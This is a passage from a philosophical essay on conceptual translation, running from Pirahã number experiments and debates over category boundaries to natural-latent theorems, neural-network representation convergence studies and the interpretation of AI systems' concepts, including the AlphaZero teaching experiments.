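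Michael Frank and colleagues tested this further in 2008 by showing six Pirahã speakers spools of thread, either adding one at a time up to ten or taking them away one at a time from ten. As the number fell, some speakers used the supposed word for "one" for as many as six spools, so it probably doesn't mean "one". Fourteen adults then did matching tasks with balloons. They were nearly perfect, even for larger numbers, when they could put a balloon beside each spool, but they made mistakes when the experimenters hid the spools or dropped nuts into a can one by one. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of quantities, and that the Pirahã can recognise exact equality without them.

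Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed this in 2012, after they repeated the simplest matching task and found mistakes with numbers above three. They suggested that the people Frank tested had done better because they had earlier been taught with invented number words. But another 2012 experiment supports the idea that number words are a tool. Frank's group found that English speakers who had to repeat words during the tasks resorted to the same kind of estimates as the Pirahã.

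If Pirahã has no exact number words, its speakers may be unable to say that there are exactly seven fish in a basket. English would then be more expressive than Pirahã about exact quantities. The gap resembles the one in Carnap's imagined community before it adopts the framework of numbers, and new words could fill it. English speakers can also explain what the Pirahã words mean, though they need a sentence rather than a single word. So this is the kind of local translation failure that Kuhn and Davidson both allowed.

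These experiments couldn't have found a completely untranslatable language, since the participants had to understand what the researchers wanted. Winawer's participants all received their instructions in English. The experiments therefore measured differences only among people who can already communicate, and so far those differences look modest.

### How far may purposes set the boundaries?

The colour studies score words by how well they inform a listener, but people also choose categories for other reasons. In "The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories" (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a biologist who tells King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon already knows all the facts about whales. He keeps the word "dag", which covers both whales and fish, because it is convenient to have the officials in charge of the sea handle whales too.

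Alexander compares categories to national borders. Turkey owned, by treaty, a small plot inside Syria that held the tomb of a revered ancestor, and a map that showed the plot as Turkish was not mistaken. His main conclusion is that classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with involves no factual error, and that the suffering it prevents is a good reason to do so.

Zack M. Davis replied in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019), an essay about whether dolphins are fish. He accepts that our interests determine which features we want to predict. But once we have settled that, which groupings help us predict those features depends on how things resemble one another, not on our wishes. His argument requires only resemblance in features that somebody wants to know about, not naturalness in Lewis's sense. In a 2021 essay he added that some categories appeal to people because they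 lead listeners to worse guesses. He thinks such a category can deceive even if everything said with it is true by definition.

The four shades help to separate the error caused by a less informative category from the error caused by misleading people. Suppose "light" covers shades 1 and 2, and a paint seller extends it to shade 3 because light paint sells for more. Buyers who know about the change will guess 2 when they hear "light", and their average squared error will rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Buyers who don't know will still guess 1.5, and their error will rise to 0.75. The seller can remove the extra error by announcing the new definition, but "light" will still be less informative than it was.

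Alexander is right that the seller who announces the change has said nothing false about the paint, but Davis is also right that information is lost, whatever the motive. The comparison with borders also obscures this loss, because people act on a border once a treaty has created it. A map that shows the border helps a traveller predict where guards will check passports, whereas calling whales "fish" doesn't make them any more like herring.

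The remaining disagreement is about whether benefits unrelated to prediction can outweigh a loss of predictive accuracy. It seems they sometimes can, since people already give up accuracy to avoid learning more words. Davis's worry is more convincing as practical advice. People who want a category for other reasons may underestimate how much it worsens the predictions of others who use the same word.

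Like a speaker of Old, Solomon could avoid the conflict by using both "mammal" and "dag", though his vocabulary would be slightly larger. An extra word doesn't help when everyone wants the same word because a law or custom attaches consequences to it, as New York's inspection law did to "fish oil".

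## When the concepts of two models can be translated

Colour words are fairly easy to translate, partly because people have similar eyes and talk about similar things. Two minds or machines with less in common might make the same predictions and explain them with quite different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one of them can be sure that its concepts translate into the other's, whatever the other's turn out to be. They start from a problem they credit to Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. (This is closer to his underdetermination of theory than to the indeterminacy of translation.)

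They answer with two theorems about probability. The theorems don't show whether actual neural networks share concepts, which other researchers have tried to measure.

### Two agents and their latent variables

Wentworth and Lorell's two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used to explain the observations. For example, someone who watches a die land a thousand times may explain the results by the die's bias, which she never sees directly.

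Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but their latent variables may look nothing alike. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: once we know the value of the latent Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias can't predict the next roll any better by looking at earlier ones.
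- Redundancy: we can work out the value of Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. So Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph if every patch shows some of the paint.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature reading, and once we know the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about a distant chunk.

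Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, since people who build such models usually want the latent to explain the whole connection between the observations.

### The two theorems

According to the first theorem, if one latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a second latent is redundant across them, then the first determines the second. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, in a form that allows for small errors. The exact case needs only four steps:

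1. Fix a value of the mediating latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same quantity, namely the redundant latent.
4. A quantity that is independent of itself can't vary. So the redundant latent has only one possible value for each value of the mediating one.

The second theorem, on translation, shows that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

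The "if" half follows from the first theorem, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if" half, we assume that Alice's latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. That makes it redundant, and we assumed that it mediates, so it is natural.

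A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible explanation of the connection between X₁ and X₂, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. It is also the largest latent that X₁ and X₂ each determine on their own. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they can translate in both directions. If only Alice uses one, Bob may draw distinctions that she cannot recover.

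### Three coins and two cards

Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, with results s, a and b. She writes s and a on one card, X₁, and s and b on another, X₂. The cards share one bit, and each also has a private bit.

| Latent | Does it mediate? | Can we read it off card 1? | Can we read it off card 2? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| s and a | yes | yes | no | no |
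| s and b | yes | no | yes | no |
| a | no | yes | no | no |
| a constant | no | yes | yes | no |

If Alice's latent is s, she can translate it into any model that Bob might have. Suppose his latent consists of b and a second variable d, which is 0 if s and b are the same and 1 if they differ. He has no variable for s, but s equals b when d is 0 and is the opposite of b when d is 1. Alice can therefore define her concept in his terms, much as we could define "green" from "gricular" and "grincular".

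If Alice's latent is s and a together, she loses the guarantee. Bob's latent might be s and b, which carries no information about the second toss, so no function of it gives a. They still predict the cards equally well, but Bob treats the second toss as chance, while Alice treats it as part of the explanation.

### Noisy copies

Now suppose the person tosses one coin and copies the result onto both cards, but each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The cards agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The true result mediates between the cards, but nobody can infer it from either card with certainty.

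No other latent does better, so this pair of cards has no exact natural latent. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) to be equal every time. All four combinations of cards can occur, so f₁(0) and f₁(1) must each equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1). The latent is then a constant, which can't explain why the cards agree so often.

Wentworth and Lorell give a general test that covers both examples. Two observations have an exact natural latent if and only if some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) always holds between them and the observations are independent given the shared value. The first pair of cards always match on the first toss and are otherwise unrelated. The noisy cards satisfy only the trivial constraint, in which both functions are constant.

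Exact constraints are rare outside of examples like these, so the approximate version of the theorems matters more in practice. It measures both kinds of error in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is how much information X₁ still gives about X₂ once we know the mediating latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is how uncertain we remain about the redundant latent after seeing only one of the observations. Someone who knows the mediating latent is then uncertain about the redundant one by at most

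ε_med + 2ε_red

A person who sees one noisy card still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the true result. The theorem therefore allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty, which makes the guarantee nearly useless, since someone who had seen nothing would have only 1 bit. If each card carried five independent copies instead of one, the uncertainty after seeing a card would be only about 0.04 bits, and the bound would be below 0.09.

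The paper's example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If all biases are equally likely, the probability of that is about 6 per cent. On average, someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the first batch's majority by 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly, meaning that the two batches are independent given the bias, so anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the first batch's majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

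The proven bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so it matters how we group them. For the same 1,000 rolls of a die, the die's bias is a much better approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls than across the individual rolls.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems show which of Alice's distinctions Bob can also draw, but not what either of them refers to, so some of Quine's doubts remain. They identify a natural latent only up to a one-to-one relabelling of its values, and proxy functions work by relabelling. A rabbit is present exactly when a rabbit stage is, so "Is there a rabbit?" and "Is there a rabbit stage?" define the same variable.

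The theorems also give no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". They don't apply to someone who expects emeralds dug up after date T to be blue, because his predictions differ from ours. Someone who speaks of grue and bleen but predicts what we do has only relabelled the values.

Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's could be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

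The agreement on predictions is a strong requirement. Alice and Bob can disagree about everything except X₁ and X₂, but their predictions about those must match exactly, because the theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not in this agreement. Two scientists whose theories predict slightly different positions for Mars do not strictly meet the condition, even if they would describe the planet's movements in the same way.

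Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into parts, and a follower of Kuhn would object to this condition. Suppose Bob groups the same three coin tosses differently, with s and a on one card and a and b on the other. He and Alice still agree about the probability of every result. But the natural latent between his cards is a, and nobody can work out s from a. Two agents can therefore make all the same predictions, each have a natural latent, and still be unable to translate one into the other.

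Kuhn thought that people learn what counts as one thing or one kind along with their vocabulary, so he wouldn't have assumed that two groups divide their observations into the same parts. But Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, such as the sky on two different nights, and Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers agreed on that division. Kuhn also later thought that everyone is born with similar abilities to track objects. Assuming a shared division is therefore reasonable for rival groups of human scientists, but a machine may not have those abilities, so we'd have to check whether it divides its observations as we do.

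### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorems don't show how common natural latents are, or whether anyone uses them. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. Such summaries are often very small compared with what they summarise, as when a single temperature stands in for the state of an enormous number of molecules. He proposes the bolder, empirical hypothesis that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones.

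*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of this research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions are the ones Wentworth's mathematics of redundant information describes. The distinction seems useful because systems could learn similar concepts for different reasons.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect systems to use natural latents where they exist. A system with limited capacity has an incentive to keep only the smallest mediator, much as a small β in the information bottleneck favours fewer colour words. A system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs has an incentive to track the information that every input reveals. These are good reasons to expect a tendency, but they don't apply to a system with spare memory and reliable inputs.

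They also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. This is evidence that humans share concepts, but humans also have similar brains, which could explain this. Neural networks are a better test because they can differ from us and from each other in how they are built and what they are trained on.

### Comparing neural networks

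A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations in each. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the tenth number in one may be unrelated to the tenth in the other.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and captions of the same photographs to language models. The more capable the language models were, the more closely the two kinds of model matched in which items they represented as similar. Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their designs, training goals and types of data differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

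Much of the later debate concerns two measures. Neighbour overlap counts, for each item, how many of its ten nearest items in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the networks' similarity scores for all pairs of items at once. Two networks could score well on the first and badly on the second. Both might place a photograph of a beagle near other dogs, for instance, but differ in how much further away they place a bus.

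Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger networks can get higher scores without being more alike:

- Larger networks usually have longer representations. Even if two networks have nothing to do with each other, their CKA is above zero, and this chance level rises with the length of the representations relative to the number of items. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on this length. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, it is always about 1 per cent.
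- Larger networks usually have more layers, and each layer has its own representation. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks of 24 layers give 576 chances of a high score, and two networks of 48 layers give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took as a threshold the score that chance would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. If the maximum possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

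(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Even among near neighbours, the models matched in which items were close but not in how far apart they were.

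Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours. They also caution that no true scale of similarity exists to check their scores against, so the lack of a trend after calibration doesn't rule out global convergence.

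### Is it scale or distance?

Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are near each other, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances.

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. With 1,024 items it has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that appear in both networks' trees. After the same calibration, this score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores were closely related across the 204 pairs of models, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

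You and colleagues then counted a shared neighbour or link for less if its length differed between the networks. At one moderate setting, a link 10 per cent longer in one network than in the other counted for about 0.39 instead of 1, and only 39 per cent of the neighbour score and 35 per cent of the tree score remained. The tendency for agreement to increase with model size also weakened as the requirement got stricter, which is more informative than the lower scores, since any stricter measure would lower them. They concluded that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

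In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that networks represent objects as having the same attributes but weight those attributes differently, which could explain this pattern. For example, two networks might both represent bats as furry and winged, but one might give more weight to wings. Animals that share many attributes would be close together in both networks, but the exact distances would differ.

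### The October reply

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object to the conclusions of both studies. Against Gröger and colleagues, they argue that calibration can remove or even reverse a trend. The threshold for CKA depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and that level can rise quickly with model size.

Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a large one has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 and 0.15/0.55 = 0.27, so the small model now scores higher. If the high threshold comes from layers other than those that produced the high score, this reversal is weak evidence of which model is more like its partner. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

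Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. A trend of 1 means that a larger model always had a higher CKA with the vision models, and −1 means that it always had a lower one:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, from the middle or the end of the networks, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They concluded that global convergence "remains open".

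This is a serious objection to using the calibrated scores to compare models of different sizes, though the calibration can still show whether two particular models agree more than chance would explain. But the reply is not decisive either. Shi and colleagues tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a trend within either family to be statistically significant. They also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the trend fell to −0.88.

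Their results also make the neighbour trend look less secure. With another standard method of preparing the representations, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. If that choice can reverse both trends, it is hard to say that either reflects a general law about larger models.

Shi and colleagues object that the spanning-tree score, though meant to be global, mostly repeats a local one. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise we could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing the longer one through which the item was connected. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by two networks' trees. The other links matched more often than chance would predict, but larger models were not shown to share more of them.

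### How much do the networks agree?

Agreement between models can be rising and still be low. On 256 captioned pictures, Shi and colleagues found that vision and language models typically shared about 9 per cent of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 4 per cent by chance. On 16,384 pictures, the models shared less than 1 per cent, though chance would give only 0.06 per cent.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives examples in which adding more pictures and captions lets each model find a better match for an item, but the models no longer find the same one. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper concludes that networks share only coarse structure. They reply that the ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 items are much closer than the ten nearest among 256, so the larger test depends on finer distinctions. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of items,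 the overlap stays roughly stable.

These two accounts seem compatible. Vision and language models match better on broad groups than on fine distinctions, and the larger test makes that visible. By contrast, the overlap between two copies of the same language model with different random starting points hardly fell as the set grew, so the mismatch on fine distinctions between vision and language models isn't just a result of the measure.

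A network's design also affects whether it becomes more like others. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares networks that predict how a scene will change. Those built on one kind of vision network, the transformer, became more alike during training, but those built on an older kind, the ResNet, did not converge with them. The language models in the other studies mostly date from 2023 or earlier, so it's unclear how far the results apply to the much more capable ones of 2026.

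None of these scores directly tests whether translation is possible. Bob's latent made up of b and d contains everything that a latent of s and b contains, but the distances between its values are different, so the two could have different nearest neighbours. A translation can therefore exist even when overlap is low. High overlap doesn't guarantee a translation, since two models could share broad groups while one lacks a distinction that the other has.

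A more direct test is to connect part of one network to part of another and see whether the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* reports some success with this. Networks that predicted well could develop interchangeable components for representing how a scene changes.

### Shared concepts and shared mistakes

If future studies find strong convergence, one could argue that so many networks wouldn't have arrived at the same concepts unless the concepts matched the world. The strength of this argument depends on whether the networks are independent sources of evidence.

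Suppose each noisy card is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and the cards agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2 per cent. But if one card is a photocopy of the other, they always agree, and the chance that both are wrong is still 10 per cent. Networks that learn from the same books, websites and photographs are somewhere between these two cases.

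Natural latents don't remove this worry. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two encyclopaedia articles. We might recover a fact about whales from either one, but we might also recover a convention about the word "fish", or a mistake that one author copied from the other. A mistake can be redundant across the articles and can explain why they match, so Alice and Bob could translate it perfectly.

Bangachev and colleagues provide some evidence that the amount of human data matters. They compared language models with models that represent the meanings of texts, and found that the representations of common English words agreed more than those of rare ones. They think that networks represent rare words less precisely because they were trained on fewer examples of them. This explanation would hold whether or not the common words express good concepts. Networks trained only on the chemistry books of 1770 would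 presumably have similar representations of phlogiston, and these would be more similar the more often the books mentioned it.

Agreement between vision and language models is harder to explain as copied error than agreement between two language models. Some of the vision models learned from images alone, and a photograph of a whale doesn't record what the photographer believed about whales. But people still chose what to photograph, and they wrote the captions used in the test. The agreement is still better evidence that something outside language shapes the representations, but it doesn't show that the resulting categories are the best ones for purposes such as chemistry.

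Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the more basic objection that similarity between networks can't establish what the networks represent, let alone that they represent the structure of reality. They rely on a problem raised by Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a network is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes occur in error, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and never be wrong. Finding a matching state in a second network doesn't settle the question, because the same question arises about that state.

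Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for. They recommend studying how particular states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks. This wouldn't require the network to share our concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many networks could converge on a representation that humans can't interpret.

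## Judging the concepts of a more capable AI system

A representation that no human can interpret might still be good. People who rely on an AI system that knows more than they do can ask whether its concepts help it predict events and draw correct conclusions, and whether those concepts preserve the distinctions that people care about.

### Two tests for a machine's concepts

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to 400 patients, half of them with their consent and half without it. The drug makes no difference to survival, which depends only on how severe the illness is:

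| | Treated with consent | Treated without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 60 of 100 die | 60 of 100 die |
| Mild illness | 10 of 100 die | 10 of 100 die |

A system that sorts the patients by severity predicts their deaths as well as anyone could from these facts. It doesn't need the concept of consent to do this, and without that concept it would rate this hospital as equal to one that always asks for consent first. A system that sorts patients only by consent can distinguish the two hospitals, but it can't predict who will die, because the death rate is 35 per cent in both groups.

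Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. In one of their examples, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. In another, a self-driving Uber killed a jaywalking pedestrian because, they say, it had no concept of jaywalking. Both systems missed something people care about, but they also made bad predictions, which testers can look for by trying a wolf on grass or a person in the middle of the road. The missing concept of consent is harder to detect because it causes no errors in the system's predictions.

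### Content that we can't express

An alien concept is one that another mind or machine uses but that no expression in our language matches. Cappelen and Dever's *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) describes how an AI system might come to have one. In their example, people in a community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. Researchers give a system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and it identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be a disease or parasite that we can name, but it could also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that no word or phrase of ours refers to it.

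Here we at least know that the system is sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't. In Cappelen and Dever's second example, we don't know even that. A map-making system is free to redesign its own methods, and gradually adopts projections that seem unnatural to us, stops separating spatial relations from temporal and political ones, and uses symbols that have meaning only in combination. Eventually we might not recognise its maps as maps. A system that writes English can pose the same problem. If a credit-scoring program prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the output means what a bank clerk would mean by it.

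Davidson argued that we have no reason to call something a language if we can't translate it. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why his method of interpretation might fail with AI:

- We might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matches its own.
- An interpreter relies on a speaker's beliefs, desires or rational actions, but an AI system may have nothing like desires, and only something loosely like beliefs.

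A follower of Davidson could accept the first point and still keep most of Davidson's view. To discover that the system groups certain patients with certain birds, we have to know that it is dealing with patients and birds, so we have already interpreted most of what it does. One missing predicate is the kind of local failure of translation that Davidson allowed.

The second point is harder to defend, because a Davidsonian can say that if a system has no beliefs, its outputs have no content at all, rather than alien content. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they aren't statements about rain. A map that nobody can interpret may likewise carry information without stating anything.

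Cappelen and Dever agree that not everything can have content. They imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are. To rule out such claims, they would ask what content does for us, such as guiding action, and whether anything in the AI system does a similar job. If a delivery robot could find its way with the strange maps and got lost whenever someone altered them, we would have a good reason to treat them as maps. But this would also help the Davidsonian, because we could watch where the robot turned and begin to work out which marks stand for roads. The map-maker is therefore more convincing as an example of something we haven't interpreted yet than as an example of something we could never interpret.

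The point about beliefs and desires also depends on the system. Cappelen and Dever mostly discuss classifiers and early text predictors such as GPT-3. A system that carries out long tasks for its users gives an interpreter much more behaviour to use as evidence.

### Finding a match or learning the concept

Cappelen and Dever suggest two remedies when translation fails. One is to find one of our concepts that corresponds to the alien one, even if their content differs. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing it, so no description translates it exactly, but "I am in pain" is close enough for most purposes. Similarly, doctors might find that the mysterious factor mostly coincides with exposure to some pollutant, and act on that.

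Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. A system without the concepts of injury and harm can't follow that law as written, so its designers would have to find a related concept that it does have. Cappelen and Dever propose checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what the system's concept applies to. This seems a better test than agreement on past cases. A concept based on visits to the doctor might match harm quite well in past cases, but the system could then reduce visits by closing clinics, without reducing harm.

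The other remedy is to acquire the alien concept and add it to our language. The easy way is to stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever object that this achieves very little. We could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means and still not understand any Greek. They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. People often use technical words this way by deferring to experts, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in the same way.

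If people can't translate an AI system's concept into their own terms, they may have to learn it by using it, as Kuhn's historian learns Aristotle's vocabulary. Some evidence from chess suggests that people can do this.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a system built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network.

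Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that humans don't have. AlphaZero explores possible continuations before it moves, and its network represents each position by numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and several that it had rejected, and looked for a direction v in the space of activations that satisfied

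v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Positions on the chosen line therefore score at least as high on the concept as positions on the rejected lines. (The inequality is reversed for plans that aim to avoid something.) Among the directions that fit, they chose one that relied on as few of the numbers as possible.

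They used three filters to find concepts worth teaching:

- Difficulty: they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would expect to score about 68 per cent against the weaker.
- Teachability: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
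- Novelty: they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both of the last two filters. Schut and colleagues then worked with four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won some kind of world championship title. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new positions. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the queenside.

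The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. That seems right, but four players are too few to show how often it would work. People also tend to improve at puzzles as they get used to them. A comparison with grandmasters who had studied random positions would help to rule out this explanation, as a similar comparison did for the student network. And a player could find AlphaZero's moves without having its concept, just as the answers of someone who has only worked with small numbers fit both addition and "quaddition".

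The filters matter more for the question about alien concepts. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples, so they did not test whether people could learn the others. They rejected 97.6 per cent of the candidates, but many of these may have been well known already or useful in only one position, so the figure does not measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond us.

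Chess is also an unusually easy case because a concept is good if it helps a player win. People want little from a chess engine apart from strong moves, so they have little reason to care if its concepts leave out other distinctions.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts. A good new word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations. It would also discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, because what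 the unit tracks probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has noticed.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that we should introduce new words even if we can already describe any concept in the words we have. They say that without the word "house", we would soon tire of describing a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". Convenience is a good reason to introduce new words, but it doesn't show that machines have concepts that English can't express.

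Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model and adjust only the numbers that represent it until prompts containing the word produce the right sort of answer. They created one word for the length of an answer, one for variety among answers, and one for what the model itself treats as a good answer. The first two teach human concepts to the model, and only the third stands for a machine concept.

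In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and other researchers trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, asked the model to explain the words in English, and tested the explanations by putting them into prompts. Some explanations included words that seemed unrelated to the concept but produced similar behaviour in the model. So a model can respond to an ordinary English word in a way that the word's usual meaning doesn't explain, which gives some support to Cappelen and Dever's worry about "Lucie is high risk".

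These experiments are better evidence that new words can control a model than that the words help people understand it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept before they know what it means. People at that stage are much like someone who knows only that "gloobish" has something to do with a red light.

### Are any important concepts beyond us?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "alien concept" more narrowly, for machine concepts that people can't come to understand even with help. The chess concepts that the grandmasters learned wouldn't count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts in this sense are important to how AI systems behave, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything important about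 a system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They compare it to the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison is suggestive, but a person could carry out every step of a simulation without understanding any of it. As they point out, researchers can already inspect every number in a neural network and still not know how it solves a problem.

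A critic could refute the strong form with just one concept that matters to a system's behaviour and that nobody could learn. But showing that nobody could learn a concept seems hard, because people who have failed to learn it may need a better teacher. A more convincing case would give an independent reason why the concept can't be learned, such as a proof that every adequate explanation is too long for a person to read in a lifetime. Even then, a defender could reply that the conjecture covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of these classes to future work.

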